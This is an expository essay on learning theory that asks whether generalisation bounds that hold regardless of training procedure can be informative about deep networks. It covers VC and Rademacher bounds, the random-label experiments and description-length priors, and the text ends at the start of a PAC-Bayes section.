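# Can generalisation bounds that ignore the training procedure be informative about deep learning?

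## What a generalisation bound says and what it may depend on

A generalisation bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the groundwork for such theorems in the 1960s. The classical theory suits deep neural networks badly. They usually have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so they can fit a training set in many ways, including ways that would be useless on new data. Yet the networks people actually train tend to do well on new data. Some researchers have responded by building facts about the training method into their theorems, usually facts about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a few examples. Others keep to bounds that hold however the weights were found. Whether such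 bounds can be informative about deep learning depends a good deal on what they may take into account and on what "informative" means.

The usual setting is classification. A training set $S$ consists of $n$ examples, each an input with its correct label, and the theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A hypothesis $h$ is a function from inputs to labels. The hypothesis class $H$ contains all the functions that a model can represent, such as those that one network architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. The training error $\hat R(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ misclassifies, and the population error $R(h)$ is the probability that $h$ misclassifies a fresh example from $\mathcal{D}$. The generalisation gap is $R(h)-\hat R(h)$. Nobody can compute $R(h)$ directly, because only a sample from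 $\mathcal{D}$ is available.

A randomly drawn training set $S$ can be unrepresentative, so a bound comes with a confidence level $1-\delta$, meaning that it holds with at least that probability over the draw of $S$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound has at most a 5% chance of failing.

Because the fresh examples come from the same $\mathcal{D}$ as the training set, the standard bounds apply only to new data of the same kind. If a classifier trained on chest X-rays from one hospital has a small gap, its training error is a good estimate of its error on further X-rays from that hospital. The gap doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on X-rays from another hospital's machines, or on images that someone has altered to fool it.

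### From one hypothesis to a whole class

Suppose someone fixes a hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. Each training example is then a coin flip that comes up "mistake" with probability $R(h)$, and the training error is the average of $n$ independent flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits how often such an average falls far below its expected value:

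$$\Pr\left[R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge \epsilon\right]\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains at length why we cannot simply substitute the trained network for $h$. Every hypothesis has its own set of unlucky samples, on which it looks much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality shows that each of these sets is small, but not which samples are in it. A training method chooses $h$ based on the sample, so it could always choose a hypothesis for which that sample is unlucky. A lookup table is one such hypothesis, because it stores the training labels and makes no mistakes on them, but guesses on everything else.

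The repair is to guard against all the unlucky sets at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so for a finite class with $|H|$ members

$$\Pr\left[\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge \epsilon\right]\le |H|\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

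$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) starts from this one-sided form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a two-sided version, which also limits how far the training error can exceed the population error and replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(2|H|)$.

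The inequality holds for every member of the class simultaneously, a property called uniform convergence, so the guarantee is the same whether $h$ was chosen by gradient descent, evolutionary search or a guess. The bound includes the term $\ln|H|$ because it must cover the whole class. This term grows slowly (doubling the class adds only 0.69), but classes of neural networks are very large.

Take a network with one million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, and 60,000 training examples, which is the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The weights have $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Many settings compute the same function, so this overcounts the class, but nobody has a better count to hand, and it gives $\ln|H| \approx 32{,}000{,}000\times 0.693 \approx 22.2$ million. At 95% confidence $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3 and disappears beside that. The gap is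 therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}200{,}000}{120{,}000}}\approx 13.6.$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is true but useless here. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound vacuous if the population error it implies is no better than guessing labels at random, which for ten equally common digits means an error of 0.9 or more. Getting the gap term below 1 for this network would take about 11 million examples, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion. With 60,000 examples, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only for classes of up to about $2^{1{,}727}$ hypotheses, roughly the number that fifty-four 32-bit weights can encode.

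Counting bits helps explain the failure. Specifying one setting of the weights takes 32 million bits, while 60,000 labels with ten possible values each contain at most about 200,000 bits. The weights could therefore store the labels about 160 times over, and the counting argument does not rule out that the network memorised them.

A perfect fit to the training set does not help either. For hypotheses that make no training mistakes, and assuming that some member of the class labels everything correctly, Zhao proves that the population error is at most $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. This holds because a hypothesis with true error $\epsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. This bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, but it is informative only when $\ln|H|$ is small compared with $n$. For the million-weight network, it is about 370.

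### Why not just use a test set?

Suppose we train a network on all but 10,000 labelled examples and count its mistakes on those 10,000. Training did not use these examples, so the network is a fixed hypothesis with respect to them, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. The margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/20{,}000}\approx 0.012$. With 95% confidence, the population error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the test error, whatever the network's size. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, gives the sample size needed for a margin of one point as roughly 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, or 10,000 by the usual normal approximation.

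13.6 points compares poorly with 1.2, but there are practical reasons to want bounds anyway. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) follows the learning theorist John Langford in dividing bounds into test-set bounds, which are tight but use up examples that could have gone into training, and train-set bounds, which use every example for both training and the bound but are mostly loose. Losing examples to a test set hurts most when data are scarce, but even then test-set bounds are hard to beat. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared them with train-set PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomised predictors, on small synthetic one-dimensional problems. The PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with one standard test-set bound, the Chernoff bound, but were looser than the test-set bound that uses the exact binomial distribution.

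Reusing a test set also makes its scores less reliable. If twenty classifiers are fixed in advance and all scored on the same 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound applies with $|H|=20$, and the margin widens only from 1.2 to 1.7 points. The problem is worse when researchers look at one model's score before designing the next, as they usually do. The new model then depends indirectly on the test set, which breaks the independence that Hoeffding's inequality needs. Dive into Deep Learning calls this adaptive overfitting, and adds that worst-case analyses of it may be too pessimistic.

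The stronger motive for studying generalisation bounds is explanation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* argues that the hold-out bound explains a network's success on unseen data only by its success on held-out data, which leaves open how training prepared the network for either. Gastpar and colleagues likewise describe a validation set as a measurement after the fact. They contrast it with the classical bound based on VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a class of functions can produce. That bound predicts behaviour over a wide range of conditions and can guide the design of new systems.

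### Five things a bound may depend on

The finite-class bound uses one fact about the model, the size of its class. Other bounds use more. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, works with one that replaces the count by a weighting. Before seeing the training data, someone gives each hypothesis in a finite or countable class a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to 1. This weighting is called a prior, though it need not express anyone's belief. For an error rate the bound then reads

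$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

again for every $h$ at once. Equal weights give back the finite-class bound. Unequal weights let its value depend on the hypothesis that training found.

The table has one example for each kind of information that can enter a bound.

| The bound depends on | Example | What enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
| the hypothesis class | finite-class bound | the number of hypotheses, as $\ln\lvert H\rvert$ |
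| the sample | Rademacher complexity bound | how well the class can match random plus and minus signs on the actual training examples |
| the learned hypothesis | prior-weighted bound | the weight that this hypothesis had before training, as $\ln(1/P(h))$ |
| the training procedure | uniform stability bound | the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause |
| assumptions about the distribution | error analysis of linear regression on sub-Gaussian data | the covariance of the inputs, given that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution |

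Most bounds in the literature mix several of these. A Rademacher bound, for instance, depends on the class as well as the sample.

Bounds that use more information are generally tighter. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, order the main families of bounds by how much each assumes, and find that performance improves overall as the assumptions increase. A distribution-free bound (one that holds for every $\mathcal{D}$) cannot guarantee in advance that the population error will be small, because the labels could be coin flips, which no method can predict. It can guarantee a small generalisation gap, or a small error when the sample turns out favourably.

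An analysis of linear regression that assumes sub-Gaussian inputs can give fairly precise values for the test error, using a formula for the solution that gradient descent reaches. However, the analysis applies only to linear regression, and only to data that meet the assumption.

### Two phrases that cause confusion

Papers use "data-dependent" in different senses. In Valle-Pérez and Louis, it describes a bound whose value is computed from the training sample. Anyone who has $S$ can in principle compute it, and the theorem can still cover every possible $\mathcal{D}$. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses "data-dependent uniform stability" for an average over training sets drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. This average is a property of the distribution, so computing it requires knowing or assuming something about $\mathcal{D}$. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization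 Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) applies the term to sets of hypotheses, specifically the part of weight space that the training algorithm visits, which depends on both the sample and the training procedure.

"Sample-dependent" and "distribution-dependent" would be clearer terms. The difference matters because a reader can check a calculation made from the sample, whereas a bound that rests on an assumption about photographs or English text is guaranteed only if that assumption is true.

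"Ignores the training procedure" can describe two different properties. A bound may hold for any procedure, or it may have the same value whichever solution the procedure finds. The finite-class bound has both properties, but Wilson's prior-weighted bound has only the first, because its value depends on the prior weight of the solution found. Suppose two teams train the same million-weight architecture on the same 60,000 examples, one by gradient descent and the other by a different search method, and both reach zero training error. The finite-class bound is 13.6 for both teams. The prior-weighted bound can differ between them, and for a solution with a prior weight of $2^{-1{,}727}$ it would guarantee a population error of at most 0.1. The search method affects this bound only through the solution it finds.

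Papers label the intermediate cases differently. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, call bounds based on the norms (roughly, the sizes) of the learned weight matrices "algorithm-dependent", because the hope is that SGD limits those norms. The theorems, however, hold for any weights, however they were found. Valle-Pérez and Louis define an algorithm-independent bound as one that assumes only that the output lies in $H$, though its value may depend on the output and the sample. They still classify these norm bounds as algorithm-dependent, because people who apply them add an assumption about which solution training returns. Gastpar and colleagues classify many of the same bounds as algorithm-independent, and acknowledge that other scholars classify them differently.

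A bound's proof is a better guide than its label to whether the bound depends on the training procedure. A bound is procedure-independent if its proof uses no property of the training method, even when the bound's value varies with the solution. If the proof needs an assumption about training, such as a limit on the number and size of the gradient steps, the bound is procedure-dependent.

### Certifying, tracking and explaining

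A bound can be informative in three separate senses, and success in one does not bring the others along.

A certificate is a valid upper bound on the population error that is clearly below the error of guessing and preferably close to the true error. By this standard, bounds have improved greatly on the earlier figure of 13.6. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bounds a network's error using a nearest-neighbour classifier that works on the network's last hidden layer. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained in the ordinary way on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, the bound is within 8.0 percentage points of the test error. The paper describes this as the tightest known certificate for a deterministic network with unmodified training. The gap is still several times wider than the margin of error from 10,000 test examples.

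A bound tracks the population error if it rises and falls with that error when the data, the architecture or the training changes. A bound that always equalled fifty times the true error would track it perfectly, but would be uninformative once the error reached 2%, because the bound would then be 100%. The finite-class bound tracks the error only slightly. It correctly falls as the training set grows, but it doubles from 13.6 to 27.2 when the network goes from one million weights to four million, while in practice larger networks often generalise as well as smaller ones or better. Its gap term is also the same whether the training labels are correct or scrambled.

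It is harder to define what it means for a bound to explain good performance. Roughly, a bound does this if it identifies a property of the network, the data or the training that accounts for the performance. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* proposes that the explanation may use no more information than the learner had, which rules out test sets. The thesis questions this condition towards its end, however, and accepts that explanatory power is to some extent subjective.

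A bound can certify that a model generalises without explaining why, as a case in Lotfi and colleagues shows. Some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds split the training data, use one part to build the prior, and compute the bound on the remainder. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the remainder. But when Lotfi and colleagues let their method choose how much of the learning to do while building the prior, it did nearly all of it there. The result was in effect a hold-out bound, with the remainder as the test set. That bound is a valid certificate, but it does not explain anything that happened while the prior was being learned.

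Two published lists of requirements make certifying and tracking more exact. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a prediction of the error to

1. scale correctly with the complexity of the data, so that it is higher for photographs than for digits and higher again for corrupted labels;
2. scale correctly with the size of the training set;
3. capture differences between architectures;
4. capture differences between optimisation algorithms;
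5. be non-vacuous, and as close as possible to the true error;
6. be efficient to compute;
7. be rigorous, with a theorem whose assumptions hold where people apply it.

Items 1 to 4 are about tracking, and items 5 to 7 are about certifying. Valle-Pérez and Louis do not expect one theory to do equally well on all seven, and they say that which items matter most depends on the application. Someone searching for a good architecture needs items 3 and 6 more than a proof, and someone deciding whether to collect more data needs item 2.

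Nagarajan and Kolter want a bound to explain generalisation, and regard their five criteria as necessary for that. The bound should (a) be small, ideally below 1; (b) vary with the network's width and depth as the real error does, for instance by shrinking as networks get wider; (c) apply to the network that SGD found, without modification; (d) increase with the proportion of randomly flipped training labels; and (e) decrease with the size of the training set at the same rate as the real error. Criterion (c) has no counterpart among the seven. They include it because several of the better bounds hold only for a compressed or randomised version of the network, not for the original.

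The fourth item of Valle-Pérez and Louis is the hardest to satisfy for bounds that hold whatever the training procedure. A bound that ignores the learned hypothesis gives the same gap for every optimiser that searches the same class, so it cannot reflect that one of them generalises better. A bound that takes the learned hypothesis into account can reflect this, but only if the optimisers' solutions differ in what the bound measures.

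## Bounds for a whole class of networks and the random-label experiment

The finite-class bound is useful only if $|H|$ is finite. A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so $\ln|H|$ is infinite unless we round the weights to a fixed number of bits. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting labellings instead of hypotheses. With two possible labels, even an infinite class can label $n$ inputs in at most $2^n$ ways, and hypotheses that agree on all of those inputs have the same training error.

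### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. Consider the class of classifiers that draw a straight line across the plane and label one side 1 and the other 0. This class can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on a line, but it shatters no set of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3.

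These line classifiers also have three adjustable weights, but the VC dimension need not equal the number of weights. Zhao gives the example of $\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(ax))$, a class of classifiers with a single weight $a$ and infinite VC dimension. A large enough $a$ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

The growth function $\Pi_H(n)$ is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on any $n$ inputs. It equals $2^n$ until $n$ reaches the VC dimension $d$. Beyond that point, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it to $(en/d)^d$, which grows much more slowly. On 100 points, straight lines can produce at most about 744,000 of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings.

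Population error depends on more than the training inputs, so the proof also compares the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Then only the labellings of the combined sample matter, and the union bound can run over them.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, collect versions of these theorems with explicit constants. Put together, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

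$$|R(h)-\hat R(h)|\le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2\,\Pi_H(n))}{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For straight lines and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 0.1 at 95% confidence. Ignoring logarithms, the first term scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$. No distribution-free bound can be much smaller, because every class has a distribution on which the worst gap is of that order.

### The VC dimension of a real network

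Most modern networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. It is piecewise linear, and Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determined the VC dimension of such networks almost exactly. Let $d(W,L)$ be the largest VC dimension that a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers can have. Then

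$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\le d(W,L)\le C\,WL\log W$$

for constants $c$ and $C$ that do not depend on the network.

The lower bound comes from an explicit construction in which a single weight can store a long string of labels as the digits of a binary fraction. The first layer selects the weight for the given input, and the later layers remove its digits until they reach the input's label. More layers can remove more digits, so the VC dimension increases with depth.

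A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units that classifies 28 by 28 colour images into two groups has about 1.73 million weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues also prove a version of the upper bound without unknown constants, which gives this network a VC dimension of at most about 116 million. If the true value is anywhere near that, 50,000 training images are far too few. The growth function can then be as large as $2^{50{,}000}$, which makes the first term of the bound 1.18. Reducing that term below 1 would take about 620 million images, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 195 billion.

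A finite-class bound that counts the possible 32-bit settings of the same weights falls below 1 at about 19 million images. The more sophisticated theorem gives a looser bound here, partly because it also covers weights of unlimited precision.

However, 116 million is only an upper limit. The near-matching lower bound guarantees only that some network of this size has a VC dimension of that order, so this network's could be lower. A measure that we can test by experiment helps us find out how flexible a particular network is.

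### Rademacher complexity

Suppose we keep the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ but flip a fair coin for each of them, giving random signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$. If hypotheses also output $+1$ or $-1$, the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class is

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(H)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

The sum is 1 if $h$ matches every sign and 0 if it matches half of them, so the complexity measures how well the best hypothesis in the class fits random signs. A class with one hypothesis has complexity 0, because that hypothesis matches half the signs on average. If the class contains only "always $+1$" and "always $-1$", the better of the two matches whichever sign came up more often, which gives a complexity of about 0.08 on 100 inputs. A class that shatters the inputs has complexity 1, the maximum.

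For two-class error rates, the worst gap in the class is at most the average of $\mathfrak{R}_S(H)$ over samples plus terms of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin also give a lower bound. If a class can fit every assignment of signs, the worst gap is at least about 0.25 on average, whatever the distribution. A high Rademacher complexity therefore means that some hypothesis in the class has a large gap, not just that the proof is loose.

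### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured this quantity almost directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on the true labels, and then again on a copy of the data with random labels, keeping the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network has between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images. The ImageNet experiments used the full-sized Inception V3 and about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

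The data came in several corrupted versions:

- partially corrupted labels, where each label has a probability $p$ of being replaced by a random class;
- fully random labels;
- shuffled pixels, with the same permutation applied to every image;
- random pixels, with a different permutation for each image;
- Gaussian noise in place of the images.

SGD fitted all of them on CIFAR-10. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and noise images were quicker to fit than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do.

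They also switched off the regularisers, which are used to discourage overfitting. These were data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (disabling random units during training). The table gives their main results, in per cent. Its random-label runs used no regularisers.

| Network | True labels, test accuracy with regularisers | True labels, test accuracy without | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
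|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 77.84 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

(Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training.)

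Without regularisers, the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones, with nothing changed except the labels. As more labels were corrupted, the test error rose steadily while the training error stayed at zero.

Regularisation does not account for the difference. Removing it lowers the test accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks by at most about five points, though it lowers Inception V3's by eighteen. Networks can also memorise random labels with regularisation on. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the three-layer network fitted the random labels perfectly, and only AlexNet failed to converge. Inception V3 reached 91% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels with both dropout and weight decay.

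Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+k$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs with $k$ coordinates. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before that input's position. The output weights can then be solved for one at a time, from left to right. For CIFAR-10 this requires only about 102,000 weights but 50,000 hidden units, so the theorem does not cover the networks in the table. The evidence that those networks can fit arbitrary labels comes from the random-label experiment.

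### What was new about it

Researchers knew that large networks are expressive well before the random-label experiment of 2016. The VC upper bound for networks of threshold units goes back to Thomas Cover in 1968, and researchers proved several lower bounds for networks during the 1990s. There was also earlier evidence that overparameterised networks can predict well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point to work from the 1990s in which such networks did so when trained by gradient methods, and in which related classifiers kept improving with more parameters after they had fitted every training example. In 2014, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues reported the same continuing improvement as they enlarged networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

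The paper still won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers called it "definitely groundbreaking work" in their summary, which Hartford quotes in slides also titled *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Some researchers have since found this reception surprising, given how old the ideas were. Others reply that the paper tested a different hope, that SGD, weight decay or the structure of natural images would keep training away from the bad functions the architecture could represent. If they did, theorists could have proved a uniform bound for the smaller class of functions that training reaches. Zhao also describes this hope and concludes that the experiment showed it to be false "in a strong sense".

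This second account seems right. A VC lower bound shows that suitable weights exist for some set of inputs, but the inputs may be strange and the weights may need impractically high precision. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary training finds suitable weights for ordinary photographs, with no change to the settings.

### The argument against class-wide bounds

The argument that people usually draw from the experiment has two premises and a conclusion.

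1. The class contains networks that fit the training set and fail on new data.
2. A bound that allows the same gap for every member of the class must allow for those networks too.
3. Therefore the bound is vacuous, even for a network that trained on true labels and generalises well.

The random-label networks do not quite establish the first premise for natural data, because they fail on data where the labels are noise and every classifier fails. We need a network that fits the true training labels and still does badly on new photographs.

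Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced networks that fitted their training data but generalised poorly. They trained a network first on randomly labelled copies of the training images, then on the true labels until it fitted all of them. With plain SGD on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 56% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for one that started from random weights, although both had perfect training accuracy. In the second stage, the weights of the network first trained on random labels changed only slightly, about as much as they needed to for it to fit the true labels.

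Data augmentation combined with weight decay almost removed the damage, giving 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from the ordinary one. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' finding about regularisers, which may matter little from the usual random starting weights but a great deal from worse ones. Regularisation doesn't make a class-wide bound informative, however, because such a bound has to cover the bad networks even if no sensible person would train one.

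### How large the bound must be

The ResNet-18 with 56% accuracy has a gap of 44 points, so any valid class-wide bound for that architecture and sample size must normally be at least that large. But an error of 44% is still much better than the 90% error from guessing on CIFAR-10. Whether the conclusion fully follows depends on what the bound may use.

The argument works exactly as stated for most classical class-wide bounds, because they do not depend on the labels. The finite-class and VC bounds depend only on the class and $n$, and the Rademacher bound also depends on the inputs. These bounds remain valid when the labels are random. The small Inception network then has a gap of 90 points, so the bound must be at least about 0.9. It has the same value when the labels are true, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing there.

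Rademacher complexity gives the same result more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained on ten classes, but they expect the same behaviour with two. If a network can fit nearly any random signs, $\mathfrak{R}_S(H)$ is close to 1, and so is the bound on the gap. The VC bound is no more informative. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a function class that can fit more than half of all labellings of $n$ points has a VC dimension of at least $n/2$. So if the three-layer network can fit most two-class labellings of the CIFAR-10 images, its VC dimension is at least 25,000, which is enough to put the first term of the VC bound above 1.

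A class-wide bound that also used the true distribution of photographs and labels could be a little tighter, but not much. In the run where Zhang and colleagues gave each label a 50% chance of corruption, the network fitted every label. It therefore made no mistakes on the roughly 25,000 images that kept their true labels, but disagreed with the true labels on about 90% of the other 25,000, where it reproduced random ones. Both halves are random samples of the same kind of photograph. The network has a single population error, which must differ by at least about 45 percentage points from its error on one of the halves. A two-sided bound that holds for the whole class with 25,000 examples therefore has to be at least about 0.45, even if it uses the true distribution. That isn't vacuous for a ten-class problem, but it is about three times the gap of the Inception network trained on all 50,000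 true labels.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss a possible way out, which is to replace the architecture's nominal capacity with its effective capacity, meaning the set of functions that the training method can reach. The experiment rules this out if the set must cover every possible labelling, because SGD also fitted the random labels. It does not rule out a narrower set containing only the networks that SGD produces when the labels are true.

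Sterkenburg and colleagues also give a version of the argument that uses noise. If even the best possible classifier has error $q$, a network that fits every training label has a gap of at least $q$, however large the sample. They conclude that bounds on the gap become vacuous in such cases. This seems too strong if "vacuous" means no better than guessing, because a bound can be tight even when noise keeps the gap from shrinking to zero. With $q=0.05$, a bound of 0.06 on the gap would guarantee that the network's error is at most 0.06, which is close to the best possible.

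### Does the experiment contradict the theory?

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, reply that there was never a paradox. An upper bound shows that the gap is small if the class is simple, which does not imply that the gap is large if the class is complex. Learning theory also includes proofs that a complex class has a large gap on at least one distribution, but nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 is such a distribution.

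They also observe that the gap depends only on the distribution, the training set and the function that training returned, so the other functions in the class don't affect it. If we add a million functions that predict badly to the class and training still returns the same one, the network's error doesn't change, but a class-wide bound may become much worse. They illustrate this with linear models that have more weights than training examples. Such a model can fit any training labels, yet if some setting of the weights predicts everything correctly, other settings with arbitrarily large weights also predict the training and test data perfectly.

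All of this is correct, and Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that the experiment refutes no theorem. But these points support the theory's consistency, not its usefulness. Anyone who makes them concedes that class-wide bounds do not explain why these networks do well, which was Zhang and colleagues' original complaint. Although the three ingredients determine the gap, one of them is the unknown distribution, so listing them is not enough to calculate the gap.

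Kawaguchi and colleagues use validation data to obtain a numerical bound. With 10,000 held-out examples and 90% confidence, they show that the population error exceeds the validation error by less than 8 percentage points, simultaneously for a trillion candidate networks. The candidates may depend on the training set in any way, as long as they do not depend on the validation set. This bound again treats every member of a class alike. It is informative because a trillion is far fewer than the number of possible settings of a million weights. However, like other hold-out bounds, it can certify that a network generalises but does not explain why.

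### What survives the argument

The second premise applies only to bounds that give every hypothesis the same gap, and statistical learning theory had alternatives long before deep learning. In Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, for example, one divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones before seeing the data. Each smaller class gets its own bound, looser for the richer classes, and all the bounds hold at once. A network that memorised random labels may belong to a rich class with a useless bound, while one that fitted the true labels belongs to a simple class with a good bound. Giving single hypotheses unequal prior weights has the same effect, and both kinds of bound hold regardless of how the network was found.

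The argument also depends on the sample size. The networks in the experiment have at least 24 times as many weights as CIFAR-10 has training images. Networks with far fewer weights than data points cannot fit arbitrary labels so easily, and some language models are that small relative to their training data.

Using the training procedure does not automatically avoid the problem either. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which depends on the training method but not on the labels. The 2021 version of their paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, presents the experiment as a way to test proposed measures of generalisation. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why the test errors differ by 76 points. To pass this test, a bound that ignores the training procedure needs a measure of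 simplicity, fixed in advance, under which networks that fit true labels are simpler than those that fit random ones. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which these enormous models are simple.

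## Bounds that favour networks with short descriptions

Description length could be such a measure. A network that has learned some regularity in photographs may compress to a small file, while a network that fits random labels has to encode those labels. The prior-weighted bound in Wilson's paper gives a tighter guarantee on generalisation for networks with shorter descriptions.

### From prior weights to file sizes

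The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the hypotheses, but the shares need not be equal. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we give each $h$ in a finite or countable class a weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. We then let the bound for $h$ fail with probability at most $P(h)\,\delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of a fixed hypothesis reaches $\epsilon_h$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon_h^2}$, so we choose the margin that makes this equal to the hypothesis's share:

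$$e^{-2n\epsilon_h^2}=P(h)\,\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \epsilon_h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that any of these bounds fails is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies $R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\epsilon_h$. We have to choose the weights before seeing the data, because otherwise we could put all the weight on the network that training returned.

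A file format that can store every hypothesis in the class is a convenient source of weights. If no complete file is the beginning of another, and the file for $h$ has $\ell(h)$ bits, then the weights $P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}$ sum to at most 1, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $0.693\,\ell(h)$. An ordinary file can be the beginning of another, so Lotfi and colleagues add a correction of $2\ln\ell(h)$, which is only 17 for a file of 5,000 bits.

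With 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a network with a 5,000-bit description has a penalty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.693\times 5{,}000+3}{120{,}000}}\approx 0.17.$$

A penalty of 0.05 allows a description of only about 430 bits, enough for thirteen 32-bit weights. A million-weight network stored without compression has a penalty of 13.6.

The prior of this kind that gives $h$ the most weight uses the shortest computer program that produces $h$. That program's length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, which nobody can compute in general. The size of any compressed file that reproduces $h$ is an upper limit on it, so using the file size instead loosens the bound but keeps it valid. We can compress a network after training by any method, provided we fixed the decompression program beforehand.

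Description length passes the random-label test. Random labels for 60,000 examples in ten classes contain about 199,000 bits. Files of $k$ bits can describe at most $2^k$ networks, which together can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings unless $k$ is close to 199,000. A network that fits random labels will therefore almost certainly need a file of about that size, which makes the penalty 1.07. The penalty does not shrink with more data, because the number of bits in the labels grows in proportion to $n$. This argument does not apply to networks that fit true labels, so their files could be smaller.

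The theorem holds for every distribution of data and every training procedure, but how tight a bound it gives depends on how far the particular solution compresses, which has to be measured.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

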